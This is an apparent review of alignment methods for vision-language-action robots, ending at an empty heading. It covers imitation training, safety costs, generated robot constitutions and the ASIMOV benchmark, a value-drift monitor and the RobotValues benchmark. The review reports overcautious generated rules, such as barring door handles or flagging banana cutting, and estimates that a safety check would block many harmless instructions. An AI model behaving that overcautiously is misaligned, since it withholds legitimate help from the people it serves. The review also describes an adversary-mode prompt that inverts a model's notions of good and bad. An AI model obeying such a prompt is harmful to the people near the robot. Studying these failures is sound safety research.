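# Aligning robots built on vision-language-action models: value anchoring, constrained training and safety verification

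## What is a vision-language-action model, and what would make one aligned?

A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a neural network that takes camera images and a plain-language instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Earlier robots mostly ran on a chain of separate programs for recognising objects, picking a goal, planning a path and driving the arm along it. Such chains cope poorly with the open-ended variety of situations in a home, though *Survey of Vision-Language-Action Models for Embodied Manipulation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) acknowledges that they are easy to interpret. The same survey dates the term VLA to about July 2023, when Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, a 55-billion-parameter model that added robot control to a network already trained on web images and text.

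An aligned VLA does what people ask while staying within safety limits and those people's values. These demands can conflict even in ordinary housework. Suppose a parent tells a home robot to carry a pan of hot water to the table while a child stands nearby. The same instruction would be routine in an empty kitchen. *GuardianBench* (2026), a benchmark for such cases, places the difficulty before the robot moves, when it has to determine whether an ordinary instruction becomes physically unsafe in the scene at hand.

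### From image to movement

*Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes three parts that nearly every VLA has. A visual encoder turns each camera image into a sequence of feature vectors, one for each small patch of the image. It has usually already been trained on web images and their captions, and engineers freeze it or adjust it only lightly. A language backbone, a large transformer like those used in chatbots, combines those vectors with the words of the instruction and often with readings from the robot's joints. An action decoder converts the result into motor commands, such as a small shift of the gripper or a target angle for each joint.

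DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026) describes one exception, NEO-VLA, which researchers at Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and Ropedia released in November 2026. It has no separate visual encoder and feeds pixels almost directly into the backbone. The argument for this design is that an encoder discards local geometry, edges and depth when it summarises an image. A robot carrying something hot past a person needs those details to judge its clearance.

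Decoders differ more than encoders do. A token-based decoder treats movement as text, typically dividing each dimension of motion into 256 bins and predicting a bin the way a language model predicts a word. To represent these bins, the open model OpenVLA overwrites the 256 least-used entries in its backbone's vocabulary (Poria, Majumder and colleagues, 2026, *10 Open Challenges Steering the Future of Vision-Language-Action Models*). This approach introduces rounding error and is slow, making around three to five predictions a second.

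A regression decoder outputs the numbers directly in a single pass. It is fast, but in its plain form it learns the average of the demonstrations when demonstrators solved a task in several ways. Li, Chen and colleagues warn that this average may not be a sensible movement. For example, if half the demonstrators pass a child on the left and half on the right, the average path runs through the child.

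Flow matching avoids this. The decoder starts from random noise and transforms it over several steps into an action, so that left and right both remain available and the middle stays improbable. Diffusion decoders, which remove noise in repeated steps, have the same advantage and usually need more of those steps. (Li, Yin and colleagues file small diffusion heads under regression, though by mechanism they sit closer to flow matching.)

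Many VLAs also predict actions in chunks. The idea goes back to a system called ACT, whose designers wanted to stop the jitter that arises when successive predictions disagree. The model predicts a run of future actions from one observation, and the robot executes them without taking in a new image. Li, Yin and colleagues call this interval a visual blind spot. Its length depends on the system. For example, fifty actions at fifty per second take one second, during which a child at walking pace covers about a metre.

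### What imitation training leaves out

Developers train a VLA in stages. The encoder and backbone first learn from web-scale images and text. Then the whole model, or part of it, learns from robot demonstrations, many of which people record by steering a robot remotely. The largest shared collection, Open X-Embodiment, holds about a million demonstrations on 22 kinds of robot. This second stage is imitation learning, or behaviour cloning, and Li, Yin and colleagues define a loss for it that, over $N$ demonstrations, amounts to

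$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T_i} -\log \pi_\theta\big(a_{i,t} \,\big|\, l_i,\ o_{i,1},\dots,o_{i,t}\big)$$

Here demonstration $i$ has $T_i$ steps and the instruction $l_i$. The terms $o_{i,1}$ to $o_{i,t}$ are the sensor readings up to step $t$, $a_{i,t}$ is the movement the demonstrator made at that step, and $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that a network with weights $\theta$ gives that movement. Training lowers the loss by making the demonstrated movements more probable.

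The formula contains only records of what somebody did and what the sensors registered, so it doesn't measure the consequences of the network's actions. For example, at one step of the pan task, two networks with token decoders might both give probability 0.9 to the demonstrated movement, a wide arc around the child. One network spreads the remaining 0.1 over slightly slower arcs, while the other puts all of it on the straight line through the spot where the child stands. Both have the same loss at this step, $-\log 0.9$, or about 0.105. A regression decoder trained on squared error has the same problem, because a movement five centimetres too close to the child gets the same loss as one five centimetres too far away.

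If everyone who recorded demonstrations kept well away from bystanders, a model that copies them faithfully will do the same in similar scenes. But the training loss is an average, so a situation that appears in one demonstration out of ten thousand gets roughly one ten-thousandth of the weight, and a laboratory recording tabletop tasks has little reason to put a toddler beside hot water. The demonstrations also cover only the states that competent people reached. If the robot's own small errors lead it into other states, it has to act where the loss never measured its actions.

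Some developers add another stage, in which the model learns from people's preferences between pairs of trajectories or from rewards for physical trials. With this stage, the training objective can account for harm. It is much more expensive and riskier than the same stage for chatbots, because the trials take place on hardware and a bad one can hurt somebody.

### Planners, and what "safe" covers

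A planner is a vision-language model that chooses the next step in words and leaves the movement to another system. It is different from a VLA, although the two often run on the same robot and sometimes share a brand name. Google DeepMind (2025) described a planner, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, that passes an instruction for each step to the VLA Gemini Robotics 1.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2* presents successors with the same division of labour. In the pan example, the planner might output "wait until the child has moved away" and later "lift the pan", and the VLA would produce the wrist angles.

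We can therefore conclude little about a VLA from evidence about a planner. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports that the newest planner halts a humanoid robot when a person is nearby and lets it resume once the area is clear. This is the company's finding about its own product, and it concerns only the decision to stop. The VLA and the motor controllers beneath it determine whether the arm keeps a full pan level as it stops.

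Safety can also be divided into physical and semantic safety. Physical safety means avoiding collisions, excessive force and other harm that engineers can specify in distances, speeds and forces, for example by setting a minimum gap between the pan and the child or a maximum tilt. Semantic safety means avoiding harm that depends on what things are and mean, such as the pan holding scalding water or a small child being likely to grab the handle. A rule to stay thirty centimetres from every obstacle misses this because it treats the child and the refrigerator alike. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) observe in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* that robot safety research was until recently mostly about collisions and hazards close to the robot. They regard semantic safety as urgent because vision-language models now control machines that can touch people.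 Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* treats physical and semantic safety as separate layers, adds operational safety as a third, and compares the layers to slices of Swiss cheese because none is a perfect barrier.

Neither sort of safety settles a choice between competing values. Even if a robot had every fact about scalds and every distance right, somebody would still have to decide whether it should wait and let dinner go cold, ask the child to leave the kitchen, or refuse a parent's direct request. Those options give different weight to obedience, protection and the child's freedom to stay in the kitchen, and people disagree about the right balance.

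The methods for aligning such robots fall into three families, which act at different points in the pan task. Value anchoring acts on the robot's decision. A value anchor is an explicit statement of values, separate from the task objective, that developers use to train or check the robot's behaviour. The best-known form is a robot constitution, a list of rules in natural language. Given a rule about hot liquids and children, the robot might choose to wait. ("Moral anchoring" has no settled technical meaning, and roboticists also use "anchoring" for keeping a model's internal representations close to their pretrained state, which protects knowledge and not values as such.) Constrained training acts on the network's weights, before the robot attempts the task. Each close pass in simulation adds to a cost, and training keeps the expected cost under a limit. Verification and filtering act on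 the actions themselves. A safety filter, for instance, takes the velocity the VLA proposes and alters it, usually as little as possible, before the motors receive it.

Each family has a different limitation. The constitution can't steady a wobbling wrist. The caution learned in training depends on what the simulator counted as a close pass. The filter can keep the pan away from the child only if another component has located the child and marked the pan as hot.

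### Counting success and harm

Success rate, the usual score for a VLA, is the share of attempts in which the robot reaches the goal before time runs out. It does not count harm done along the way, such as splashing a child while moving a pan to the table. In *SafeVLA-Bench*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how much unsafe behaviour this score misses. They left two existing simulated test suites unchanged, replayed the robots' trajectories and checked them against limits on contact force, tilt, the disturbance of nearby objects and several other quantities. All fifteen policies that succeeded in more than 90 per cent of tabletop tasks broke at least one limit in 18 to 28 per cent of episodes. In kitchen tasks, 38 to 56 per cent of the successful runs were unsafe by this standard.

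Those percentages can include minor events, such as nudging a salt shaker, because one of the limits is a displacement of five millimetres. The simulated scenes also contain no people, and Fan and colleagues note that detecting human proximity, heat damage and actual spills would need further signals. Of the dangers in the pan example, their checks would mainly register a spill, using a held object's tilt of more than 15 degrees as a proxy.

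A safety cost records degree as well as occurrence. It is a number added up over an episode each time the robot does something defined as unsafe. Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, compute it from signed margins $q_k$, one for each type of hazard $k$. For heat the margin is the distance to the hot region minus the smallest distance allowed. A margin below zero is a violation. Cost starts earlier, as soon as the margin drops below a warning threshold $\epsilon_k$:

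$$CC = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, g_k\big(\max(0,\ \epsilon_k - q_k(s_t))\big)$$

where $s_t$ is the state at step $t$, $w_k$ is the weight of the hazard and $g_k$ is a function that makes deeper intrusions cost more. Applied to the child, with a minimum distance of 50 centimetres and a warning band of 20, a robot that lingers at 60 centimetres violates nothing and still accumulates cost at every step. One that swings wide early accumulates none.

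A robot that never moves gets a perfect score on cost, so cost alone is not enough. Lyu and colleagues therefore sort episodes into four outcomes: safe success, unsafe success, safe failure and unsafe failure. Safe success, which means reaching the goal without a single violation, corresponds to what the parent wanted. The rates of the other three outcomes are misleading on their own. In the tabletop tests of Fan and colleagues, the older model OpenVLA-7B had the lowest rate of unsafe success, 10.8 per cent, because many of its unsafe episodes were also failures. Incompetence doesn't make a robot cautious either, since the weaker models that Lyu and colleagues tested failed more dangerously than the stronger ones.

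Stopping a robot may not make it safe, either. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) criticizes guards that simply block a dangerous step, because blocking also aborts the task, and many household risks emerge halfway through a neutral instruction. For example, if a guard freezes a robot while it is holding a full pan of hot water above a child, the child is still in danger.

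### Assurance, and what counts as new

Claims that a robot is safe can have very different kinds of support. A proof starts from a mathematical model of the system, such as equations for how the arm and its surroundings move, and derives that no unsafe state can follow. The conclusion is certain for the model, but it applies to a real kitchen only as far as the kitchen matches the model. For example, a proof that assumes children move at no more than one metre per second does not cover a child who runs. Poria and colleagues note that model predictive control, which plans short stretches of motion from explicit dynamics, offers safety guarantees in structured settings but relies on accurate models.

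A statistical bound provides a stated error rate instead of certainty. It uses a sample of past runs to set an upper limit on how often violations will occur in future runs, provided those runs resemble the sample. If a robot completes 200 independent runs without a violation, the 95 per cent upper bound on its true violation rate is $1 - 0.05^{1/200}$, about 1.5 per cent. For a robot that carries hot water once a day, a violation rate at that bound would mean one violation about every ten weeks.

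A test result describes only the cases that were tested. Fan and colleagues state that their safety rate measures compliance with the limits they chose, not certified physical safety. They report 95 per cent confidence intervals for this rate, which support inferences about further episodes of the same simulated tasks but not about a robot in a real home.

Distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which a model is trained or tested and those in which it is used. For a robot, the object may be new, such as a glass saucepan with a short handle instead of the steel one in the demonstrations. The wording may be new, as when the parent says "bring that over before it cools". The scene may change, with a narrower passage, evening light or the child up on a stool. The task may be one the robot never practised, such as draining pasta over the sink. The robot's body may also differ,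 and a longer arm moves its elbow through space that the old arm did not enter.

These do not appear to be equally dangerous. In simulations by Lyu and colleagues, changes to the scene layout or the camera image degraded safety far more than ordinary rewording did. Poria and colleagues describe VLAs as often brittle in unfamiliar environments and on unfamiliar robots, even after training on about a million episodes, so developers must collect new demonstrations. Google DeepMind, however, claims that its current VLA completes tasks it has not trained on and that developers can adapt it to any two-armed robot in a few hours. Both claims are about capability, and the fact that a robot can drain pasta without having practised it does not mean it has learned to keep the steam away from a child's face.

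## Can written principles anchor a robot's decisions to human values?

A robot that learns by copying people picks up their values, good or bad, along with their movements. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, call this mimetic alignment. The machine imitates what people do or say, such as their preferences, survey answers or recorded behaviour. In anchored alignment, designers tie the machine's behaviour to intrinsic values, meaning things worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness, health and physical security. A mimetic machine would be about as honest as the average person, while an anchored one would always be honest except where moral philosophers already accept lying, such as when a gunman asks where your spouse is.

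Kim and colleagues argue for anchoring on logical grounds. "Few people tell the truth" doesn't imply that lying is ethical, because the premise describes what people do and the conclusion is about what is right. Philosophers call this mistake the naturalistic fallacy, a name G. E. Moore coined in 1903. A system that only observes people has only descriptions to work from. Kim and colleagues grant that adding the premise that machines ought to have our values would make the inference valid, but they reject that premise. Most people cheat a little, and a machine that imitated them would do the same. People also don't want all the values they observe in others, so on reflection they would not endorse the premise.

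Kim and colleagues' most useful example for robotics is a wheelchair built by Johnson and Kuipers that learned to keep to the right by watching pedestrians. It behaved well because the pedestrians did, and Kim and colleagues suggest that a crowded New York street might have produced a "demon wheelchair". In a follow-up, *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles*, Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) point out that whoever chooses well-behaved pedestrians as training data has already applied ethical principles. The same is true of choosing demonstrations to train a VLA. A laboratory that discards recordings in which the arm passes close to a bystander is applying a rule about bystanders, but a family that buys the robot can't read that rule or object to it.

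Anchoring still needs observation, because principles apply to facts. One of the principles Kim and colleagues propose, generalization, holds that an agent's reasons for an action must remain believable if everyone with those reasons acted the same way. Suppose agent $a$ wants an item on display in a shop and can get away with stealing it. Write $R(a)$ for these two reasons together and $A(a)$ for the theft. The plan is ethical only if

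$$\Diamond_a P\Big(R(a)\wedge A(a)\wedge \forall x\,\big(R(x)\Rightarrow_x A(x)\big)\Big)$$

where $P$ means "it is physically possible that", $\Diamond_a$ means "$a$ can rationally believe that", and $\Rightarrow_x$ means that $x$ takes the reasons as justifying the action. The theft fails, because if everyone with these reasons stole, the shop would install security and the thief could no longer expect to get away with it. In other cases the answer depends on local custom. Driving into moving traffic without waiting for a gap is acceptable where other drivers expect it and make room, and only observation can establish whether they do. A delivery robot joining a stream of people in a hospital corridor would need the same sort of information. Kim and colleagues call this combination of anchored principles and observed facts hybrid alignment.

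The logical point seems right to me, but it is limited. It shows that at least one value premise has to come from outside the data, but not which one, and writing down a bad principle doesn't make it better. The 2018 paper also contains no experiment.

### Writing a constitution from pictures

Kim and colleagues want to derive principles from the logic of action. In *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*, Sermanet and colleagues instead have a model write rules about particular situations and then combine them into a robot constitution. Whether such a constitution is anchored in the philosophers' sense depends on where its rules get their authority.

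The process starts with video frames of harmless scenes in homes and offices, recorded by mobile robots and by people wearing head-mounted cameras. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a vision-language model, proposes an edit that would make a scene risky, such as adding a small child next to the robot or a chainsaw on the table, and an image generator, Imagen 3, makes the edit. Gemini then writes several contexts for the new picture and, for each context, instructions with desirable, neutral and undesirable results. The right action can depend on the context. For example, grasping a chainsaw may be right for a demolition robot, but not for a robot butler clearing a dining table. In the same output, Gemini writes rules against the undesirable instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being".

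This produces a very long, repetitive list of rules. The researchers tried picking rules at random and having a model summarise them by theme, but a procedure they call auto-merge gave better results. Auto-merge goes through the list and adds a rule to the constitution only if it isn't already covered and doesn't conflict ethically with the rules already there.

In the next step, auto-amending, a language model invents a situation in which following a rule would be wrong, amends the rule to handle it, and repeats this until it finds no further counterexample or reaches a set number of rounds. Asimov's First Law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, might stop a robot surgeon from making a life-saving cut, so the model adds a clause about minimising harm. For the home robot, the starting rule might be "never carry hot liquid near a child". If a pan were about to boil over beside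 the child, leaving it there would be worse, so the amended rule would allow the robot to move the pan away. The researchers found that rules tend to become general and wordy after ten rounds.

Injury reports supplied questions for the tests. The researchers used 338,265 cases from 2023, collected by a US surveillance system covering about 100 hospitals with emergency departments. Gemini turned them into first-person scenarios, such as a 68-year-old woman about to stand on the edge of a chair to reach a closet shelf. The method can also derive rules from these reports, but the generated robot constitutions in the experiments used only rules from images.

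The injury questions are therefore a modest test of whether the rules transfer to a new kind of material. Gemini 1.5 Pro agreed with human judgements on 89.7 per cent of them without a constitution, and on 94.7 per cent with a six-rule constitution generated from images. The validation set has only 163 human labels for injuries, so the difference is about eight answers. Asimov's Three Laws lowered Gemini's score to 87.6 per cent but slightly raised GPT-4 Turbo's.

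### What the constitution scores measure

The benchmark, ASIMOV, combines the edited pictures, the injury scenarios and a set of written dilemmas, some taken from science fiction. A model receives the constitution, a scene and an instruction, and answers whether the instruction violates the constitution. The researchers treat a "yes" as a prediction that the instruction is undesirable and compare each answer with a human label. Their alignment score is the share of answers that match.

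People supplied the reference judgements by voting. The validation data contain 1,140 human labels, 789 of them for the edited pictures, while the roughly 2.9 million instructions in the training data have none. Sermanet and colleagues accept that desirability varies between people and cultures, and they leave others to collect labels from many places and groups. Kim and colleagues would classify such a vote as mimetic. They call voting a notoriously flawed moral tool, citing Pennsylvania's constitutional convention, which voted 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote. By their standard, a generated constitution is less anchored than its explicit text suggests, because a model trained on human writing drafted the rules and they were graded by popular agreement.

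The researchers scored each constitution in an ordinary mode, where the model answers normally, and an adversary mode, where a prompt tells it to reverse its ideas of good and bad but still follow the constitution strictly. This is meant to separate what the text contributes from what the model already knows. The best-known result, a rise from 68.7 to 80.6 per cent, is the average of the two modes for a constitution of 32 generated rules after five rounds of amendment.

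| Constitution | Length (characters) | Ordinary | Adversary | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's Three Laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Three Laws, amended ten times | 1,101 | 81.5% | 54.0% | 67.7% |
| 32 generated rules | 2,990 | 79.1% | 58.4% | 68.7% |
| 32 generated rules, amended five times | 33,776 | 86.7% | 74.6% | 80.6% |
| 128 generated rules, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

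For a robot that nobody has tampered with, the results in the ordinary mode matter most, and the gains there are much smaller. With the original 32 rules, the model scored 79.1 per cent, below the 83.6 per cent it scored with no constitution. Amending the rules raised the score to 86.7 per cent, about three points above the score with no constitution. Sampling error would be around two points in either direction if the 1,140 labels were independent, and it is probably larger because many instructions share a scene. The three-word constitution "Do no harm" scored 86.3 per cent in this mode. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that high scores for such short texts may reflect the underlying model more than the constitution.

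The comparison with no constitution is also biased towards constitutions. Without one, the model has to judge whether an instruction is desirable, which the researchers consider more ambiguous than whether it breaks a rule. The bias is larger in the adversary mode, because the prompt reverses the ideas that the desirability question relies on.

Amending a constitution doesn't always improve it, and ten rounds lowered the average for the Three Laws from 75.1 to 67.7 per cent. The top score of 84.3 per cent is the best of 339 constitutions compared on the same benchmark, so some of its lead is probably luck. Gemini also wrote the scenes, instructions, rules and amendments, and then answered the questions. The researchers kept the training and validation material separate, which prevents direct copying, but a constitution could still do well because the test contains the sort of hazard Gemini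 tends to generate. They were concerned about this bias and collected 159 instructions by hand for scenes where the answer depends on the picture, such as "Place finger under this", which may be harmless or dangerous depending on what "this" is.

Sermanet and colleagues also tried the check on live video calls. When a hand was on the chopping board, the model gave a 92 per cent score for a violation and proposed removing the hand. In another call, it flagged cutting a banana as a violation of a rule protecting fragile items. One generated rule barred the robot from touching door handles without adult supervision. This would severely limit a home robot, though the researchers note that a healthcare establishment might want such a rule.

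I think these cases show the best reason to have a constitution, which is that a family can find the door-handle rule and delete it, but can't do that with a tendency stored in a network's weights. Sermanet and colleagues make the same argument and recommend that people review and edit any generated constitution before use. They add that small models built for fast robot control may lack the safety knowledge of larger ones, so a shared text could help make up the difference. But people can realistically review only short texts, and the best-scoring constitution is nearly 300,000 characters long, about the length of a short novel. Putting all of it into every request also slows the robot's checks.

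### How Gemini Robotics uses these data

Google DeepMind has also used this kind of data in training. *Gemini Robotics* (Gemini Robotics Team, 2025) describes a VLA of the same name and Gemini Robotics-ER, a vision-language model for spatial reasoning that can serve as a planner. The team post-trained Gemini Robotics-ER on ASIMOV questions, adjusting its weights after the main training. This puts the values partly in the weights, where they can't be edited line by line like a constitution in the prompt.

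The team found that Gemini Robotics-ER and the general model Gemini 2.0 Flash performed similarly on ASIMOV, which compares models' answers with human judgements of whether an action is safe. Constitutions improved the scores, and both constitutions and post-training reduced the damage from the prompt that reverses good and bad. In one example, an 82-year-old is reaching for a mug on a top shelf and the instruction is to balance on a chair. Gemini Robotics-ER, given a constitution, classified this as a violation and suggested a step stool with handrails or a mug that is easier to reach.

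In a separate round of fine-tuning, the team trained the models to refuse requests to point at something in an image when the answer would rest on biased generalisation instead of anything visible. An example would be a request to point out the dishonest person in a group photograph. The refusal rate rose from 20 to 96 per cent. Pointing is a little closer to robot behaviour than answering a safety question, since a planner can use points to direct a movement, but the result concerns a narrow kind of request.

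The team reports the ASIMOV post-training for Gemini Robotics-ER but not for the VLA. The VLA is built on Gemini Robotics-ER and may inherit some of the effects of that training, though later training on robot movements can erode what a model knew about harm. Neither the constitution nor the post-training replaces the separate controllers that the team relies on for collisions, contact forces and stability. According to *Gemini Robotics*, a VLA needs to work with safety-critical controllers at the lowest level of the system, which handle such limits through motion planning and force control.

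The same team's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) adds reasoning in words before movement. After the planner gives the VLA an instruction, the VLA can write a short description of the next movement, such as "move the gripper to the left", before producing motor commands. The team says the combined system has several layers of safety, with explicit reasoning about possible violations. In the pan example, the planner could write that a child is within reach of the handle and withhold the instruction to lift.

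Written reasoning gives a person or another program something to check before the arm moves, and the team argues that this transparency improves safety. But the team measured progress on tasks with several steps, such as sorting clothes by colour, which the thinking mode improved by turning a complex request into simpler movements. A robot could improve at such tasks without getting any better at avoiding people. The written description also may not match the movement that follows, and "move the gripper to the left" doesn't specify how fast the gripper will move or how close it will come to the child's face.

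Google DeepMind released an updated benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, alongside the 1.5 models. For the later Gemini Robotics 2 generation, the company found that its planner halts a humanoid near people, which is evidence about a robot's behaviour and not only its answers.

### Watching for drift

A constitution is fixed until somebody edits it, while a robot that keeps learning can change. Ravindran (2025), in *Moral Anchor System*, proposes a monitor for this problem, which he calls value drift. The anchor here is a running estimate of the machine's values, with no written rules for the machine to follow. The estimate is a vector $\mathbf{v}_t = [u_t, e_t, r_t]$, whose entries stand for how strongly the system pursues utility, how much empathy it shows to those affected and how closely it follows rules at time $t$. The monitor can't observe these quantities directly, so it maintains a probability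 distribution $B_t$ over them and updates it in two steps after each action $a_t$ and observation $o_t$:

$$\bar{B}_t(v) = \int P(v \mid w, a_t)\, B_{t-1}(w)\, dw, \qquad B_t(v) = \eta\, P(o_t \mid v)\, \bar{B}_t(v)$$

Here $v$ is a possible current state of the values and $w$ is a possible state one step earlier. The first equation predicts where the values have moved, the second updates that prediction with the new observation, and $\eta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The monitor raises an alert when the entropy of $B_t$, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, exceeds a threshold. A second component, a recurrent neural network, reads the last 50 estimates and forecasts the next five, so that an alert can come before the values drift. A person receives the alerts on a dashboard and can override decisions. If they dismiss three alerts in a row, the threshold goes up.

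I doubt that entropy is the right signal. It measures the monitor's uncertainty about the robot's values, not how bad those values are. A robot that had become steadily and obviously reckless would leave little uncertainty, so it might trigger no alert.

Ravindran tested simple learning agents in a simulated five-by-five maze, not robots, and created drift by adding noise to the table of values an agent uses to choose its moves. This made the agent greedy and careless about safety. The maze does not appear to contain anyone the agent could harm, so it is unclear what the empathy entry could have measured.

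The results are also weaker than the abstract suggests. Ravindran claims 85 per cent detection accuracy there and a false positive rate that falls to 0.08, but the results table gives average detection rates of 0.64 to 0.73 and false positive rates of 0.55 to 0.59. The monitor therefore raised an alert on more than half of the steps where nothing was wrong. If one step in twenty had drifted, only about 6 per cent of alerts would be real, assuming a detection rate of 0.73 and a false positive rate of 0.56. The reported "drift reduction" of up to 73 per cent is the detection rate multiplied by 100, so it doesn't show that the system prevented any drift. The monitor takes only about 1.2 milliseconds per alert, but that speed is not much use with so many false alarms.

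### From judging an action to acting safely

The evidence for robot constitutions therefore rests mainly on models that classify descriptions of actions. Sermanet and colleagues write that a robot can effectively reject unconstitutional actions, but their scores come from question answering. They propose a separate "safety brain" that would check every instruction before it reached the robot's body, but they did not build it for this work. Several other steps must also work before a correct benchmark answer leads to safe behaviour in a kitchen.

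A robot has to notice a hazard before it can apply a written principle to it. Many ASIMOV instructions state the harm explicitly, such as pouring boiling liquid into a trash bin or crushing trash while ignoring a nearby child. The researchers acknowledge that a model can often classify the instructions for their edited pictures without using the pictures. In the pan example, the parent only asks the robot to carry the pan to the table, and the danger comes from a child the instruction doesn't mention. The child may also arrive after the check, when the robot is already carrying the pan.

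The check also has to cover the movement. One of the generated rules is to "move slowly and predictably when working near humans". A model can compare that rule with the instruction "carry the pan to the table", but the instruction doesn't specify a speed or a path. The VLA sets both afterwards, in motor commands that aren't checked against the constitution. So even if the instruction passes the check, the arm can still swing the pan over the child's head.

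The check can err by allowing harmful instructions or by blocking harmless ones, and the benchmark's overall accuracy score doesn't show how often it does each. Suppose that the amended constitution's 86.7 per cent accuracy held in a home, that errors were equally likely for harmful and harmless instructions, and that one instruction in a hundred was harmful. Out of 1,000 instructions, the check would miss one or two of the ten harmful ones and block about 130 of the 990 harmless ones, and most families would switch it off. The actual balance of errors might be better or worse than in this example.

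Finally, a robot that recognises an action as undesirable still has to choose what to do instead, and its constitution may permit several responses that prioritise different values. RobotValues, another benchmark, tests planners on conflicts between values, which yes-or-no questions about a single instruction don't cover.

A more direct test would put a robot in the same scenes, record both its answer and its movement, and count how often a correct answer came with a safe movement. The ASIMOV scores can't show this because they were produced without any robot moving. They are more informative when a model fails. If a planner is given a picture of a child beside a hot pan and approves lifting the pan, that is a good reason not to use it in a kitchen.

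## What do robot planners do when human values conflict?

*ROBOT VALUES* (Han, Kim and Jo, 2026) introduces RobotValues, a benchmark of 8,707 household scenes in which a planner has to pick one of several reasonable actions. The paper introduces the benchmark with the example of a household robot that comes to a hallway where water has spilled and a woman is crouching against the wall, crying. The robot can mop up the water before somebody slips or try to comfort her. A robot constitution would probably permit both, so it wouldn't settle the choice.

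### Building the scenes

Recording real families at such moments would invade their privacy, so Han and colleagues generated the scenes with AI models. They sampled respondents evenly across 64 countries from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and living conditions, and combined each person with one of ten rooms and one of five times of day. A language model then created a resident based on the respondent's age, household size, health and job, and wrote a scene in which reasonable observers could disagree about what a robot should do next.

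For each scene, a model proposed 17 actions, each based on a different value, such as dignity, efficiency or obeying the owner. A model then wrote first-person reactions to every action on behalf of each person the decision would affect. A model used these reactions to identify which value each action puts first. GPT-5.4-mini sorted the resulting specific labels, such as "gentle deference to support elderly independence", into ten broader norms from earlier research on domestic robots. Among these norms, "accommodation" means fitting in with what people are doing, and "security" means safeguarding sensitive information, not physical protection.

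Finally, an image generator drew each scene from the robot's viewpoint, with no part of the robot visible, so that the test would suit any hardware. The planner receives the picture, a short text about the robot's task and recent events, and the list of actions.

Just over half of the 16,000 initial scenarios survived filtering. At each stage, GPT-5.4-mini answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a scene was realistic or an action was safe, and a single "no" led to rejection. One researcher then spent about 30 hours reviewing the remaining 10,073 images and discarded 1,366. This left 59,612 actions, or just under seven per scene.

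Two of the researchers also compared the automatic judge's ratings with their own on about 100 items per stage. They measured agreement with the F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and is lowered by both wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected items. Averaged over the separate questions, the score was 0.88 for scenarios and higher for the other stages. But it was 0.68 for the overall decision to keep or reject a scenario, so the judge's decisions often differed from the researchers'.

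### Safety before privacy

Han and colleagues tested ten vision-language models that roboticists use, most of them with two to eight billion parameters. Each model saw every scene five times, with the actions in a different order, and chose the action it considered most appropriate. To turn the choices into a ranking of values, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model, a method for ranking competitors from the results of their matches. When a model picks an action, that action's value wins a match against the value of each action it passed over. The method then finds a strength $w_i$ for each value $i$ that fits the results:

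$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{w_i}{w_i + w_j}, \qquad s_i = \log w_i - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log w_j$$

Here $P(i \succ j)$ is the probability that value $i$ beats value $j$, $K$ is the number of values and $s_i$ is the reported score. A value that scores one point more than another would win about 73 per cent of the matches between them. Safety accounts for 27 per cent of the actions and privacy for only 8 per cent, but this imbalance doesn't create a preference, because if a model chose at random, any two values would on average beat each other equally often.

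Safety and accommodation scored highly across the models, while privacy and security scored low. A robot with these priorities might enter a room to check a wet floor while someone is dressing there.

It is harder to say whether this ranking is wrong, because the study didn't ask people to choose between the same actions. Han and colleagues are concerned by the low privacy score because earlier studies found that privacy affects whether people are willing to use household robots. The filter had also removed reckless actions, so the models were mostly choosing the most protective of several acceptable options, which some residents would want and others would find overbearing.

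### Asking for a different priority

In a second task, the researchers told each model which value to put first. When that value matched the model's usual choice in the scene, the model picked a correct action about 74 per cent of the time on average. When it conflicted with the model's usual choice, accuracy fell to about 19 per cent.

On the conflicting requests, six of the ten models did worse than random guessing, which would have scored about 20 per cent. The high score on matching requests is weak evidence that the models were following instructions, because a model that ignored the request and repeated its usual choice would also score well.

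Han and colleagues tested whether models fail to recognise which action serves the requested value, or recognise it and still do not select it. They asked the models which value each action puts first. Even when a model answered correctly, it followed conflicting requests only 15.9 to 29.3 per cent of the time, so better recognition alone would not fix most of the errors.

Vague category names may explain some of the failure. Helping a frail man out of a chair could count as safety, consideration or accommodation, and the model has to predict which one the labelling model assigned. Average accuracy on conflicting requests rose to about 25 per cent when the specific labels replaced the ten norms, even though fewer actions usually match a specific label, which makes a correct answer by chance less likely.

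Training helped much more. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-2B, one of the smallest models, on 70 per cent of the scenes. Its accuracy on conflicting requests in unseen scenes rose from 18.0 to 77.8 per cent, so small models can learn the task. But part of the gain may come from learning how the labelling models label actions, because the same generators produced the training and unseen scenes and the same models labelled both. On a separate set of written questions about values, accuracy rose only from 48.0 to 53.5 per cent.

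The benchmark also makes the decision easier than it would be at home. The researchers told the scenario generator to make the tension visible in a single picture, whereas a real robot first has to notice the conflict. It also has to think of its own options, and no filter has removed the dangerous ones. In the hallway, the best response may not be on the list, such as warning the woman about the water and then asking whether she is all right. Larger planners might do better, but Han and colleagues left out Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 because of its cost and usage limits.

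### Judgements that change with the presentation

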